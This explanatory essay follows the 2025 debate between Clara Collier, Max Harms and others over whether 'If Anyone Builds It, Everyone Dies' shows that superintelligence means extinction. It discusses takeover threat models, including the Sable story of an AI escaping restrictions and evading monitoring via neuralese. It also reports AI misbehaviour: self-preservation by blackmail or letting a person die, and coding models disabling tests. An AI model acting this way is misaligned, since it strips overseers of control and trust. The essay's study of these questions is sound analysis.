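# Clara Collier on AI risk and her critique of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

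## Clara Collier, Asterisk Magazine and the book she reviewed

Clara Collier is the editor in chief of Asterisk, a San Francisco Bay Area magazine that publishes long essays and debates, many of them about artificial intelligence. In September 2025 she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds humanity as a whole in all or nearly all mental abilities, everyone will die. In her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier concluded that they had not made that case.

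She thinks the conclusion depends on AI jumping quickly from below human level to far above it, a premise the book hardly mentions. Without such a jump, she argues, people could learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and nobody could be certain that they would fail. She also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares cite today's AI systems where these support the thesis and rely on pure reason where they don't. She points out that the core of the story has stayed the same since 2008, while the technology has changed almost completely. She advises newcomers who want the real argument to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

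Collier counts herself among the people who "seriously worry about superintelligent AIs". She also calls herself a rationalist, a member of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the group blog LessWrong and that treats good reasoning as a skill to practise. Two prominent bloggers, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, had recommended the book to general readers even though they were much less sure of its main premise. Collier understood the temptation to do the same, since the book draws attention to a risk she believes in, but she declined to. She wrote that details matter because slightly different stories of how AI might take over call for quite different research and policy.

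That is also why the review annoyed people who share her worry. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), Max Harms (2025) agreed that details matter but argued that she had got them wrong. Harms thinks the book's argument doesn't need a sudden jump, and that slow progress would not give humanity a second chance. Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and where Soares is president. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Harms had read Asterisk from its first issue and hoped the review would help "our cause", but came away "sad and confused".

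### Asterisk and its backers

Asterisk came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and counts advanced AI among its main concerns. Collier set the magazine up for people who care about improving the world but would never follow the internal debates on the movement's own forums. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, was the magazine's first fiscal sponsor.

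Most of Asterisk's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that works on catastrophic risks, including AI. Its support began in January 2022. Open Philanthropy (2023) then recommended $937,231, which went through the Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) records a further $1,134,769 that went directly to Obelus, the nonprofit that now publishes the magazine. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* records that Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving. Asterisk's *About* page lists donors, subscriptions and a Coefficient Giving grant as the magazine's sources of income. The editors say there that they have full editorial independence and disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder.

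In 2025 the editors were already trying to diversify the magazine's funding. Asterisk sought $70,000 on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, to train new writers on AI. The editors explained that they did not want to be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective", especially on AI. According to Manifund's *Asterisk Magazine* page, two donations of $60,000 and $10,000 covered the sum. The programme, called the *AI Blogging Fellowship*, had room for 15 people. None of this money gives the magazine an obvious reason to play down AI risk, since its largest known backer funds work on that risk.

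The editors' description of Asterisk has changed too. They first called it a journal of ideas from in and around effective altruism. They now call it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area", and the *About* page doesn't mention effective altruism. The magazine's temperament seems unchanged. The editors describe their team as proudly pedantic and want readers who will trace a claim back to its source. Collier's review fits this temperament, with a footnote correcting the book on the prose style of early modern alchemists.

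### How the magazine has presented AI

The magazine's position on AI dates from June 2023, when it devoted an issue to the subject. The opening editorial, *Why Worry?*, is signed "The Editors", so it is a collective statement and not Collier's alone. When the editors commissioned the first essays that January, they expected to have to persuade people that the problem deserved any attention. By June, the British prime minister had called AI an existential risk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had gone public with their concern, and a backlash had followed.

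The editors took the backlash seriously. They thought it fair to ask whether this is another round of Silicon Valley hype, why anyone should trust people whose careers depend on investing in AI or on protecting the world from it, how a computer program is supposed to take over anything physical, and whether the topic distracts from harms that AI might already be doing. They agreed that the language models of 2023 fell short of the hype and wrote that they had "yet to be sold on any particular story of certain doom," but they were still scared.

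The editors were extrapolating from the previous decade, in which AI systems had become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them. They saw no reason to think that human intelligence is a natural ceiling, or that such lucrative progress would have to stop. They wrote that people are bad at predicting technology more than a few years ahead, and that the most reliable method is still to extend current trends, which pointed to AI that matches or exceeds humans within our lifetimes. They acknowledged that this might not end badly, because progress might stall, AI systems might surpass people at every task yet have no goals of their own, or politicians and executives might be sensible about what they delegate, but they wrote that "we don't want to count on it."

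This modest argument has one weak point. A trend in capability supports the claim that powerful AI is coming, but it is little evidence of whether such AI would want to take control. On that question, the editors referred readers to the many experts who had made the full case at length. Yudkowsky and Soares spend whole chapters on it. In 2023 the editors went no further than "a real and plausible threat", which was roughly Collier's position when she reviewed the book two years later.

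Asterisk's editors declined to pick one story about AI and instead printed several in *03*, the 2023 issue. Kelsey Piper contributes a field guide to AI safety, whose theme is that researchers who have worked on the subject for more than a decade still disagree strongly. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debate whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. Beth Barnes discusses how to test whether a model is safe before its release. Sarah Constantin asks what happens to AI if computer chips stop improving, and Avital Balwit proposes regulating AI through the chips themselves, which are scarce and easy to track.

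*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, five months before the review, is the conversation most relevant to the later quarrel. In it, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed how fast AI can change the world and whether anyone will see the change coming. Cotra was then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, the magazine's funder. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*.

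Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI agents can improve. An agent that books travel or runs errands has to meet unusual cases and learn from its failures, and much of that learning can only happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. This takes time, and people are reluctant to be test subjects where mistakes have serious consequences. Cotra asked what would follow if an AI with millions of practice runs in games, code and simulations needed only a little real-world data to become, say, a lawyer. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his view, but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

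They disagreed more about warning signs. Cotra feared that AI companies would use their systems almost entirely for AI research, releasing just enough products to keep investors interested. The rest of the world would then notice little until very capable systems arrived, perhaps after only a few years, leaving governments no time to respond. Narayanan expected the effects outside the companies to come gradually over decades, whatever happened inside them. He preferred to assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and to build defences against weak versions of the problem so that the defences improve as the models do. Cotra doubted that this would work if powerful misaligned systems coordinated against human control, because people could then no longer rely on some AIs to keep others in check.

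When pressed on why he expected plenty of warning, Narayanan gave three reasons. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that good research practice could help make it so. He also said that without assuming continuity, the argument for costly precautions has the same form as an argument for preparing for aliens to land tomorrow. The third reason explains why someone might want continuity, or find policy hard without it, but it isn't evidence that progress will be continuous.

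Both said what would change their minds. Cotra described a hypothetical look inside the AI companies that showed AI systems taking over team leadership and procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan called that "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views, and he backed rules that would force companies to disclose such things. He could also imagine supporting some form of pause if a careful trial showed AI guiding high-school students through making smallpox, and if a pause would actually keep that capability from attackers. Cotra hoped that progress would depend on gathering masses of data for each job, because harms would then appear first in small forms and people would have many chances to correct them. But she thought it plausible that things would end up near what she called the "one-shot" end of the spectrum. Collier and her critics also disagree about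 whether humanity gets many tries or one.

Asterisk kept pairing opponents after the review. In November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together two camps. One camp wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and thinks AI will probably transform the world within a decade. The other, Kapoor and Narayanan, expects something closer to the spread of electricity or the internet. The five co-authors agreed on a good deal, including that alignment remains unsolved, that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous, and that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can would not be a normal technology if it came within ten years. Collier edited the piece and published it on Asterisk's blog.

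By 2026 Asterisk had shifted its attention towards jobs. In *All Work and No Play* (2026), an editorial signed "Clara & Angela", Collier and managing editor Angela Chen wrote that economists' forecasts for human labour depend on their modelling assumptions, so they had asked writers to look at specific jobs in specific places, including India's IT industry. Collier's essay in that issue defends the American work ethic. She thinks people are lucky that impersonal paid employment can meet their need for respect and accomplishment, and that they will miss it if it disappears.

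### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a superintelligence. He soon came to fear superintelligence and turned the institute towards its risks. Soares joined in 2014 and became executive director a year later. Collier traces the core of their view to mailing lists, papers and blog posts, mostly from 2005 to 2008, and she thinks roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat it.

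The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a wording that appears on LessWrong's *Superintelligence* page. Collier uses a stricter definition when describing MIRI's view, an AI that exceeds all humans put together. The difference matters because an AI could beat every individual expert and still be too weak to defeat humanity.

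An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. An AI becomes better than people at AI research, so it produces a better AI, which is better still at AI research, and each round comes faster than the last. People in the field also call this FOOM. Fast takeoff means a rapid, sharp rise from below human level to far above it on most intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion could cause a fast takeoff, but one can believe in either without the other. For example, a new training method might produce a leap without any self-improvement. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI 2027* forecasts progress without breaks that accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research.

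The book begins from the claim that superintelligence is possible and will come. Machines have advantages over brains in speed and memory, and chess and Go programs went straight past human level without stopping there. Peter Wildeford broke the rest of the case into numbered points in a review that Harms quotes at length. With some of the points merged, it runs like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems; they do not craft them. Engineers write a training process, which adjusts the system's internal numbers little by little until its output improves. Nobody designs the inner workings that result, and nobody knows how to write chosen values into them.
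2. Training for broad competence gives a system aims of its own as a side effect. Intelligence does not bring kindness with it, so these aims will not match human values, and training the system to be nice won't fix that.
3. Almost any aim makes power useful. A system with long-term goals has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and remove threats. Humans use resources and might switch it off, so it gets rid of them, without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such a system would no more happen to create a future of flourishing people than people happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.
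4. Humanity gets one try. Engineers usually master a hard technology by failing and trying again. The first time someone builds an AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (the first critical try), a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.
5. Extinction therefore follows with near certainty, whoever does the building. A careful company with good intentions fares no better than a reckless one.
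6. The only reasonable response is an immediate, verified, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. Governments would agree on it by treaty and monitor computing hardware, down to anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. As a lesser first step, they should at least prepare the means to stop later.

Chapters seven to nine illustrate the argument with a story. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable finds a way around the restrictions Galvanic trained into it, escapes, and eventually takes over the world.

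The first three steps don't depend on speed. An AI could acquire strange aims and a use for power over thirty years as well as over thirty days, so Harms is right that Collier's complaint about a missing explanation doesn't affect them. The complaint does affect the claim that humanity gets only one try, and therefore how certain the fifth step is. Harms guessed this, and Collier confirmed it in her reply, saying she suspected the real crux was whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one shot.

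### The exchange in September 2025

The book and the review both came out in September 2025. On 18 September, Vaniver (2025) linked to the review in *More Was Possible*, a LessWrong post with the same title, and discussed it in the comments. Vaniver was torn between finding Collier's criticism sensible and thinking that she had missed the point. Vaniver was also impatient with the whole genre, commenting that an ordinary reader does not care which LessWrong poster is right about the danger threshold, and would probably want to shut everything down after hearing even what the optimists believe.

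Harms's rebuttal was online by 22 September, and Collier replied beneath it. She opened by saying that her drafts had tried to distinguish FOOM, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity (a break between one AI and its predecessors so large that lessons from the earlier ones no longer apply). She conceded that in the end she "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". A longer argument with other commenters followed, much of it about what exactly Sable does overnight.

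The review therefore exists in two versions, and the replies by Vaniver and Harms quote the earlier one. In that version, Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect an intelligence explosion, an idea she called "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the revised version, she complains instead that they don't explain fast takeoff, and she no longer uses the phrase "load-bearing". She also reports that Yudkowsky responded to the earlier version by denying that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

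## Does the argument for extinction need a sudden jump in AI ability?

Collier's main objection concerns how much follows from having only one try. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets one try at aligning a superintelligence, and will therefore fail.
2. Having one try dooms us only if we can't learn enough from weaker AIs beforehand.
3. Weaker AIs will teach us too little only if superintelligence is radically different from them, which means a discontinuity.
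4. Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend a discontinuity. Fast takeoff gets two sentences in their introduction.
5. So they haven't shown that extinction is nearly certain.

Gradualism is the view that AI will advance in steps small enough for people to learn from each before the next. Collier thinks it gives a fairly strong reason to believe that humanity *might* be fine, though she doesn't conclude that it will be, and she thinks the book doesn't deal with it properly. She also thinks the record favours gradualism. AI has improved quickly, but along fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier points out that we have had plenty of time in between.

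Her revisions matter at the third step. In the version that Harms quotes, she wrote that the book assumes today's AIs are too unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" for present work to be relevant. The current version replaces that phrase with "the superintelligence we'll have to deal with". This makes the objection stronger, since lessons from today's AIs could stop applying even if AIs don't improve themselves.

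In her comment beneath Harms's rebuttal, Collier says the version of her argument she stands by is about a radical discontinuity between the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-level abilities across the board) and the systems before it. By her account, a fast takeoff alone isn't enough for the book's case, because she writes in the same review that even "relatively fast and continuous" progress would give us more than one shot.

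### Harms's reply

*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers the earlier version, but most of its reply applies to both versions. Harms starts with the book's early chapters, whose arguments hold at any speed of progress. Harms still thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but says one of the most useful things about the book was seeing how little the argument depends on one.

Collier also tied the argument to a single AI that outgrows everybody else. Harms sees no reason why several couldn't rise together, and published a novel with that premise, *Crystal Society*, in 2016. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for it, writing that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily.

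Harms then accuses Collier of treating continuous progress as if it were slow. She had cited *AI 2027* as a milder picture, in which competing AIs become more capable over years and people have many chances to catch them misbehaving. But *AI 2027* reaches an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends, and the competition mostly makes things worse, because nobody wants to fall behind. Harms doesn't think anyone expects there to be no warning signs. Developers already see a steady trickle of them and carry on, because none is blatant enough to make them stop.

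Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Earlier spaceflight has taught us a lot that would help, but we would still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Studying weaker AIs is like fighting easy enemies in a role-playing game before the final boss. It builds skill, but any failures along the way are at related and probably easier tasks.

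Harms is right about this. Gradual progress offers practice, which "more than one shot" describes poorly. But the asteroid example doesn't show that extinction is nearly certain, since a well-prepared crew with one attempt might well succeed. The argument also needs the claim that practice won't be enough. Harms adds that claim by imagining Yudkowsky's answer, which is that present work is insufficient but not irrelevant, and that even a decade of smooth progress wouldn't save a civilisation that isn't capable of solving the problem.

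### One try, and what people can learn before it

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published three years before the book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) complains that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. The first is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. The second is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second.

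Invented numbers can illustrate how much the distinction matters. Suppose that today's methods would have a 50% chance of failing on an AI that could take over the world. Three generations of weaker AIs come first, and each offers lessons that could halve that chance. The chance of failure at the critical try is 6.25% if the lessons carry over and still 50% if they don't, even though there is exactly one critical try in both cases. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should put the risk at about 28%.

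Harms's answer fits another case, in which the lessons carry over but barely help. If the chance of failure starts at 99% and each generation removes only a tenth of what remains, it is still about 72% at the critical try, without any discontinuity. The third step of Collier's argument is therefore too strong as it stands, because a problem can be too hard for the practice available. But 72% is well short of certainty, and to get close to it, Yudkowsky and Soares need the lessons to be almost worthless or the problem to be extraordinarily hard.

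They do argue that alignment is extraordinarily hard. They compare it to building space probes, whose defects often show only after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run away faster than the operators can react; and computer security, where defences have to survive an intelligent adversary. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds these comparisons informative but shaky, because superintelligence has no clear precedent and other comparisons make alignment look easier.

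The lessons may also not carry over, because an AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting to. The first AI that could succeed may therefore be the first to scheme seriously. Harms calls this a hard call and doesn't rest the argument on it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the book's online supplement. Kraus reports that they say an AI people can test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, and that relying on earlier techniques is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

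Kraus can't see why they expect such a clean break, and suggests that they may have in mind something like the leap from chimpanzees to humans. But an AI's situation could change abruptly without a jump in its abilities. Those abilities could rise smoothly past the point at which a takeover would work, and its behaviour might change there because its options have changed. The remaining question is whether there are crucial phenomena that researchers couldn't have observed in weaker models, even if they had looked harder. Buck Shlegeris raised it in an argument with someone else, and a commenter on Harms's rebuttal quotes him.

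Christiano thinks researchers can study at least some of them early, including AIs that deliberately look more aligned than they are. Developers can also keep training their systems as ability rises, so a method developed on a weak AI doesn't have to work immediately on a vastly stronger one. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the same commenter quotes, adds that people won't have to align a superintelligence without help, because they would first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align the next one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust. They may be right, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are useful for this research and reliably don't kill people.

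Christiano is more optimistic about the science than about the institutions. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it's too late. In the example, the lessons may be available, but people may still not act on them.

### What it takes to take over the world

Harms defines the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier replied that such an AI can take over the world by definition, which leaves open whether every misaligned superintelligence could. She calls taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that success depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so no particular IQ guarantees it. She expects a huge range of abilities in which AIs outdo human experts but still can't overthrow humanity by themselves. She thinks the outcome in that range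 depends on how people respond, both on their own and with the help of other AIs.

Her main example is biology. In the book's story and in older MIRI discussions, an AI gains power by using engineered organisms. Collier doubts that intelligence alone would be enough for this, because the data may not exist and computer simulations may be too crude. The biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do it without many rounds of slow real-world experiments. She suspects that persuasion and prediction have similar limits.

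Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in Kraus's summary, that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, design its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up progress, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to build, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Better security at AI companies and biology labs would also block some routes, and cheap AI models could monitor stronger ones for signs of malice.

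Collier's point is stronger for the AIs that come before superintelligence than for superintelligence itself. By superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares mean an AI that exceeds humanity as a whole, and even Christiano, who rejects much of Yudkowsky's picture, sees very little chance of people keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. But people would also get their practice from these earlier AIs, because a failed takeover attempt would leave survivors who know more than they did before. Harms would answer that the survivors still have no experience of an AI strong enough to win. In a later comment, Harms suggested that the deepest disagreement with Collier was about takeover, but didn't pursue it.

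### What happens to Sable

Collier and her critics also argued over whether the book's own story contains a sudden jump in ability. In the story, Sable has three technical advances over earlier AIs when Galvanic starts the overnight run. One is that it reasons mostly in long strings of numbers, called neuralese, which its makers can only partly translate back into words.

Collier wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. A commenter objected that Sable only has more of a general ability it already had, which is to keep generating ways to solve a problem until one works. Collier then listed what she thought was new: because of one breakthrough, Sable realises for the first time that it wants new skills and can acquire them by changing itself, finds a workable plan for getting round its training, and develops neuralese.

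Another commenter found mistakes in the list. Galvanic's engineers had built the neuralese, and there were three breakthroughs. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that AIs as far back as 2024 had thought about how to avoid retraining, so Sable's thoughts aren't unprecedented. Collier accepted the correction about neuralese and said the imprecision was "on me". She also agreed about the earlier AIs but thought they were irrelevant, since none of them could deliberately edit itself during training to reason better. The commenter agreed that this ability was new and "in some sense discontinuous" with what came before.

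The neuralese correction does little to weaken Collier's argument. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that Sable does later develop a new way of thinking on top of what the engineers built, which both raises its abilities and defeats the monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm for thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, which stays silent when the thinker starts thinking about electricity. The same commenter defends them, however, because a change that scrambled Sable's reasoning without making it any cleverer could also have defeated the monitoring. A further commenter gives the example of a humourless overseer who can keep an earnest AI in line but misses what it means once it learns sarcasm.

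Harms says the story has nothing like an intelligence explosion until Sable already controls the planet, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that a takeover doesn't need one. That answers Collier's first wording, but it is a weaker answer to her second, because the decisive change still takes one night. In a passage quoted in the thread, Scott Alexander also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". Even the commenter who corrected Collier expects reality to be a bit more continuous than the story, and guessed that the story was about as strange as an 80th-percentile outcome.

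Her deeper complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares decide the contest by their choice of adjectives, calling Galvanic's safeguards "shallow tricks" and Sable's abilities "deep". She also asks what a deep safeguard would look like, and why all the copies of Sable stay aligned with one another throughout the takeover. Her critic replied that the preceding chapter argues at length that any given safeguard must fail against some level of intelligence. That seems likely, but it leaves open whether safeguards could improve as fast as the AIs do.

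Kraus noticed a different kind of jump in the story. Sable starts out able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous, then-unsolved math problem, yet the world has hardly changed. Galvanic does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. If AI reaches that level step by step, people will have reacted to the earlier steps, well or badly, but the story leaves out most of those reactions.

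### Barnett's case against a single critical system

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Harms's rebuttal, goes further than Collier and denies that there will be a critical try. Without a sudden and local takeoff, he expects control to pass from people to AIs gradually, through many systems, none of which is decisive. He thinks developers can release imperfect AIs, see what goes wrong and fix the next ones.

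Barnett draws an analogy to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered humans would eventually surpass ordinary ones in every way, but nobody would build "the superhuman" who then seizes the world. Engineered people would get more capable with each generation and gradually acquire more wealth and more of the senior jobs. Barnett grants that they could stage a coup at some point, but thinks the gradual version is more likely.

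One commenter replied that Barnett had mistaken what the argument is about. A critical try is any point at which people would permanently lose control if alignment failed, however capable the AI is. Barnett has to claim that people can contain every failure and try again, no matter how capable AIs become. The commenter thought this was a fair position, though it is more ambitious than it first sounds.

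Another commenter argued that the point of no return may come long before any AI takes over. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI, but people in the same thread were now citing the market's dependence on AI as a reason not to ban its development. A gradual transition can trap people in this way without any single system being to blame. A third reply was that if companies build enormous data centres for one kind of AI and somebody then discovers a much better algorithm, the hardware for a sudden leap will already be there. The response was that new algorithms also take time to scale up, and that sensible AIs would hesitate to build a successor they couldn't align with themselves.

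Barnett's picture has no single dramatic launch, but the transition it describes could still be irreversible. Fixing problems in the next version works only while people can still withdraw the current one, and a society that has gradually handed its companies and armies over to AI may no longer be able to do that.

### Fast progress without an obvious break

Measurements of AI progress bear on the third step of Collier's argument. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

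A month before the review appeared, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for horizons was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. At the 2025 rate, horizons grow about six and a half times in a year. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress without "any very large jumps", which is close to what Collier said. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

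The trend is fairly solid, although the individual numbers are less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a steady doubling doesn't necessarily mean steady growth in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. We also can't infer from a time horizon on software tasks how close an AI is to being able to take over the world.

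So far this looks like the "relatively fast and continuous" progress that Collier thought would let people learn as they go. It also supports Harms's point that continuous doesn't mean slow. Even at the 2025 rate, AIs' time horizons would grow about 40-fold during a two-year alignment project. Some of the project's findings might still hold for the newer AIs, but the researchers would have little time to check.

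The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion may also have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026), abilities are advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

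Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that AI ability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. When unreleased models are counted too, progress looks like a general acceleration. Gradualism relies on people learning from each generation of AI before the next arrives, and the people now best placed to learn from them are employees of the companies building them.

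## What can today's AI systems show about future ones?

People can learn from weaker AIs only if those AIs reveal something about stronger ones. Collier's second objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares use today's AI systems as evidence when the systems look alarming but set them aside when they look manageable, which makes the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She thinks Yudkowsky himself, as a young blogger, described this failure to change one's beliefs as the facts come in.

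Collier also thinks the book has to discuss today's AI, because by far the best argument that extraordinarily advanced AI might exist is that fairly advanced AI exists already and keeps improving. Yet by her account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that studying today's models can teach us nothing about superintelligence. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes that current AI is the best argument. The commenter says I. J. Good had good reasons to foresee superintelligent machines decades ago, because human brains show that intelligence is possible and machines lack some of the brain's limitations.

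Harms disputes the second half. The book is full of examples from current systems, and it calls interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, "heroes". Harms thinks these examples mainly show how far anyone is from a mature understanding of alignment. That lesson is real but narrower than the one Collier wants, because it doesn't establish which of developers' methods will keep working.

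### Grown AI and hand-built AI

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have alien values partly because modern AIs are grown, not crafted. Collier finds this broadly reasonable, but notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. He was sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake. Collier asks why it matters that today's AI is grown if hand-built AI would have ended up with alien values too.

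Harms agrees that the argument doesn't depend on any particular architecture, but gives several reasons for discussing one anyway. Readers know ChatGPT, and the details show that Yudkowsky and Soares understand the technology. The details also show which tools developers have for aligning these systems and how little anyone understands about their inner workings. Harms calls this ignorance a massive reason why alignment is hard, though not the only one.

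Collier and Harms also disagree about what Yudkowsky used to argue. According to Collier, he expected an AI's values to change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself into a superintelligence, and Soares still believed this as of 2022. In that case, how programmers had built the earlier, weaker version would hardly matter. Harms says that "to my memory this was never the argument". In Harms's account, the problem was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to design a process that would arrive at them. Researchers did discuss value drift, but Harms doesn't recall Yudkowsky ever treating it as the whole problem.

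Harms is relying on memory, so the denial doesn't settle what Yudkowsky argued in 2006. The two accounts are also compatible, since programmers could write the wrong values, and those values could then change. Either way, Yudkowsky was already expecting disaster before anyone was growing AIs like today's. Two arguments can legitimately support the same conclusion, but the newer one needs its own evidence.

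Yudkowsky has at least changed his mind about the details. In a recent remark that Harms quotes, he says the book puts less weight on his old worry about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music or freedom. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. An AI might learn goals that look roughly right in training but turn out, in new situations, to be very different from what its makers hoped for.

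Yudkowsky and Soares support the newer route with an analogy to evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would come to love ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who co-founded Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world, reject the comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that natural selection can only act on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will probably come to share the moral views of the people around them.

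Finer control should make an AI's behaviour follow its training more closely. But this is most reliable in situations the training covers, and Yudkowsky is worried about situations outside it.

### Sydney

Collier thinks that growing AIs from human writing might make them less alien, because the writing contains human values and ways of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, to illustrate how strangely AIs can develop. Its messages turned jealous and angry after it failed to break up the marriage of Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist. Collier compares Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she doesn't find all that alien. She also objects that the book never mentions how well developers have dealt with the problem. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

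Collier would agree with Yudkowsky and Soares if they replied that these fixes for a small model from 2023 might not work on more capable and autonomous systems. But she finds it unconvincing to argue from the faults of present systems without telling readers about existing solutions.

Harms doubts that Collier knows what Sydney's motives were, or that Sydney was an agent with motives at all. That doubt is fair, but it also makes Sydney a poor example for the book, because it applies as much to inferring alien values from Sydney's messages as to inferring human jealousy.

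Harms also denied that a model is well aligned just because it is rarely hostile, and mentioned an AI that called itself MechaHitler, chatbots that feed users' delusions, and coding models that quietly disable the tests their work has to pass. Harms then wrote that it is not a "well-known fact" that anyone has solved alignment for present models, and offered Collier a bet, to be settled by a survey of alignment researchers. A commenter pointed out that Collier had claimed only that current techniques work reasonably well against behaviour like Sydney's. Harms accepted this and regretted letting anger turn "into snark".

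In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### How much good behaviour should count

The book's online supplement has a longer list of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, several models choosing to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots driving users to psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives, and not if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human.

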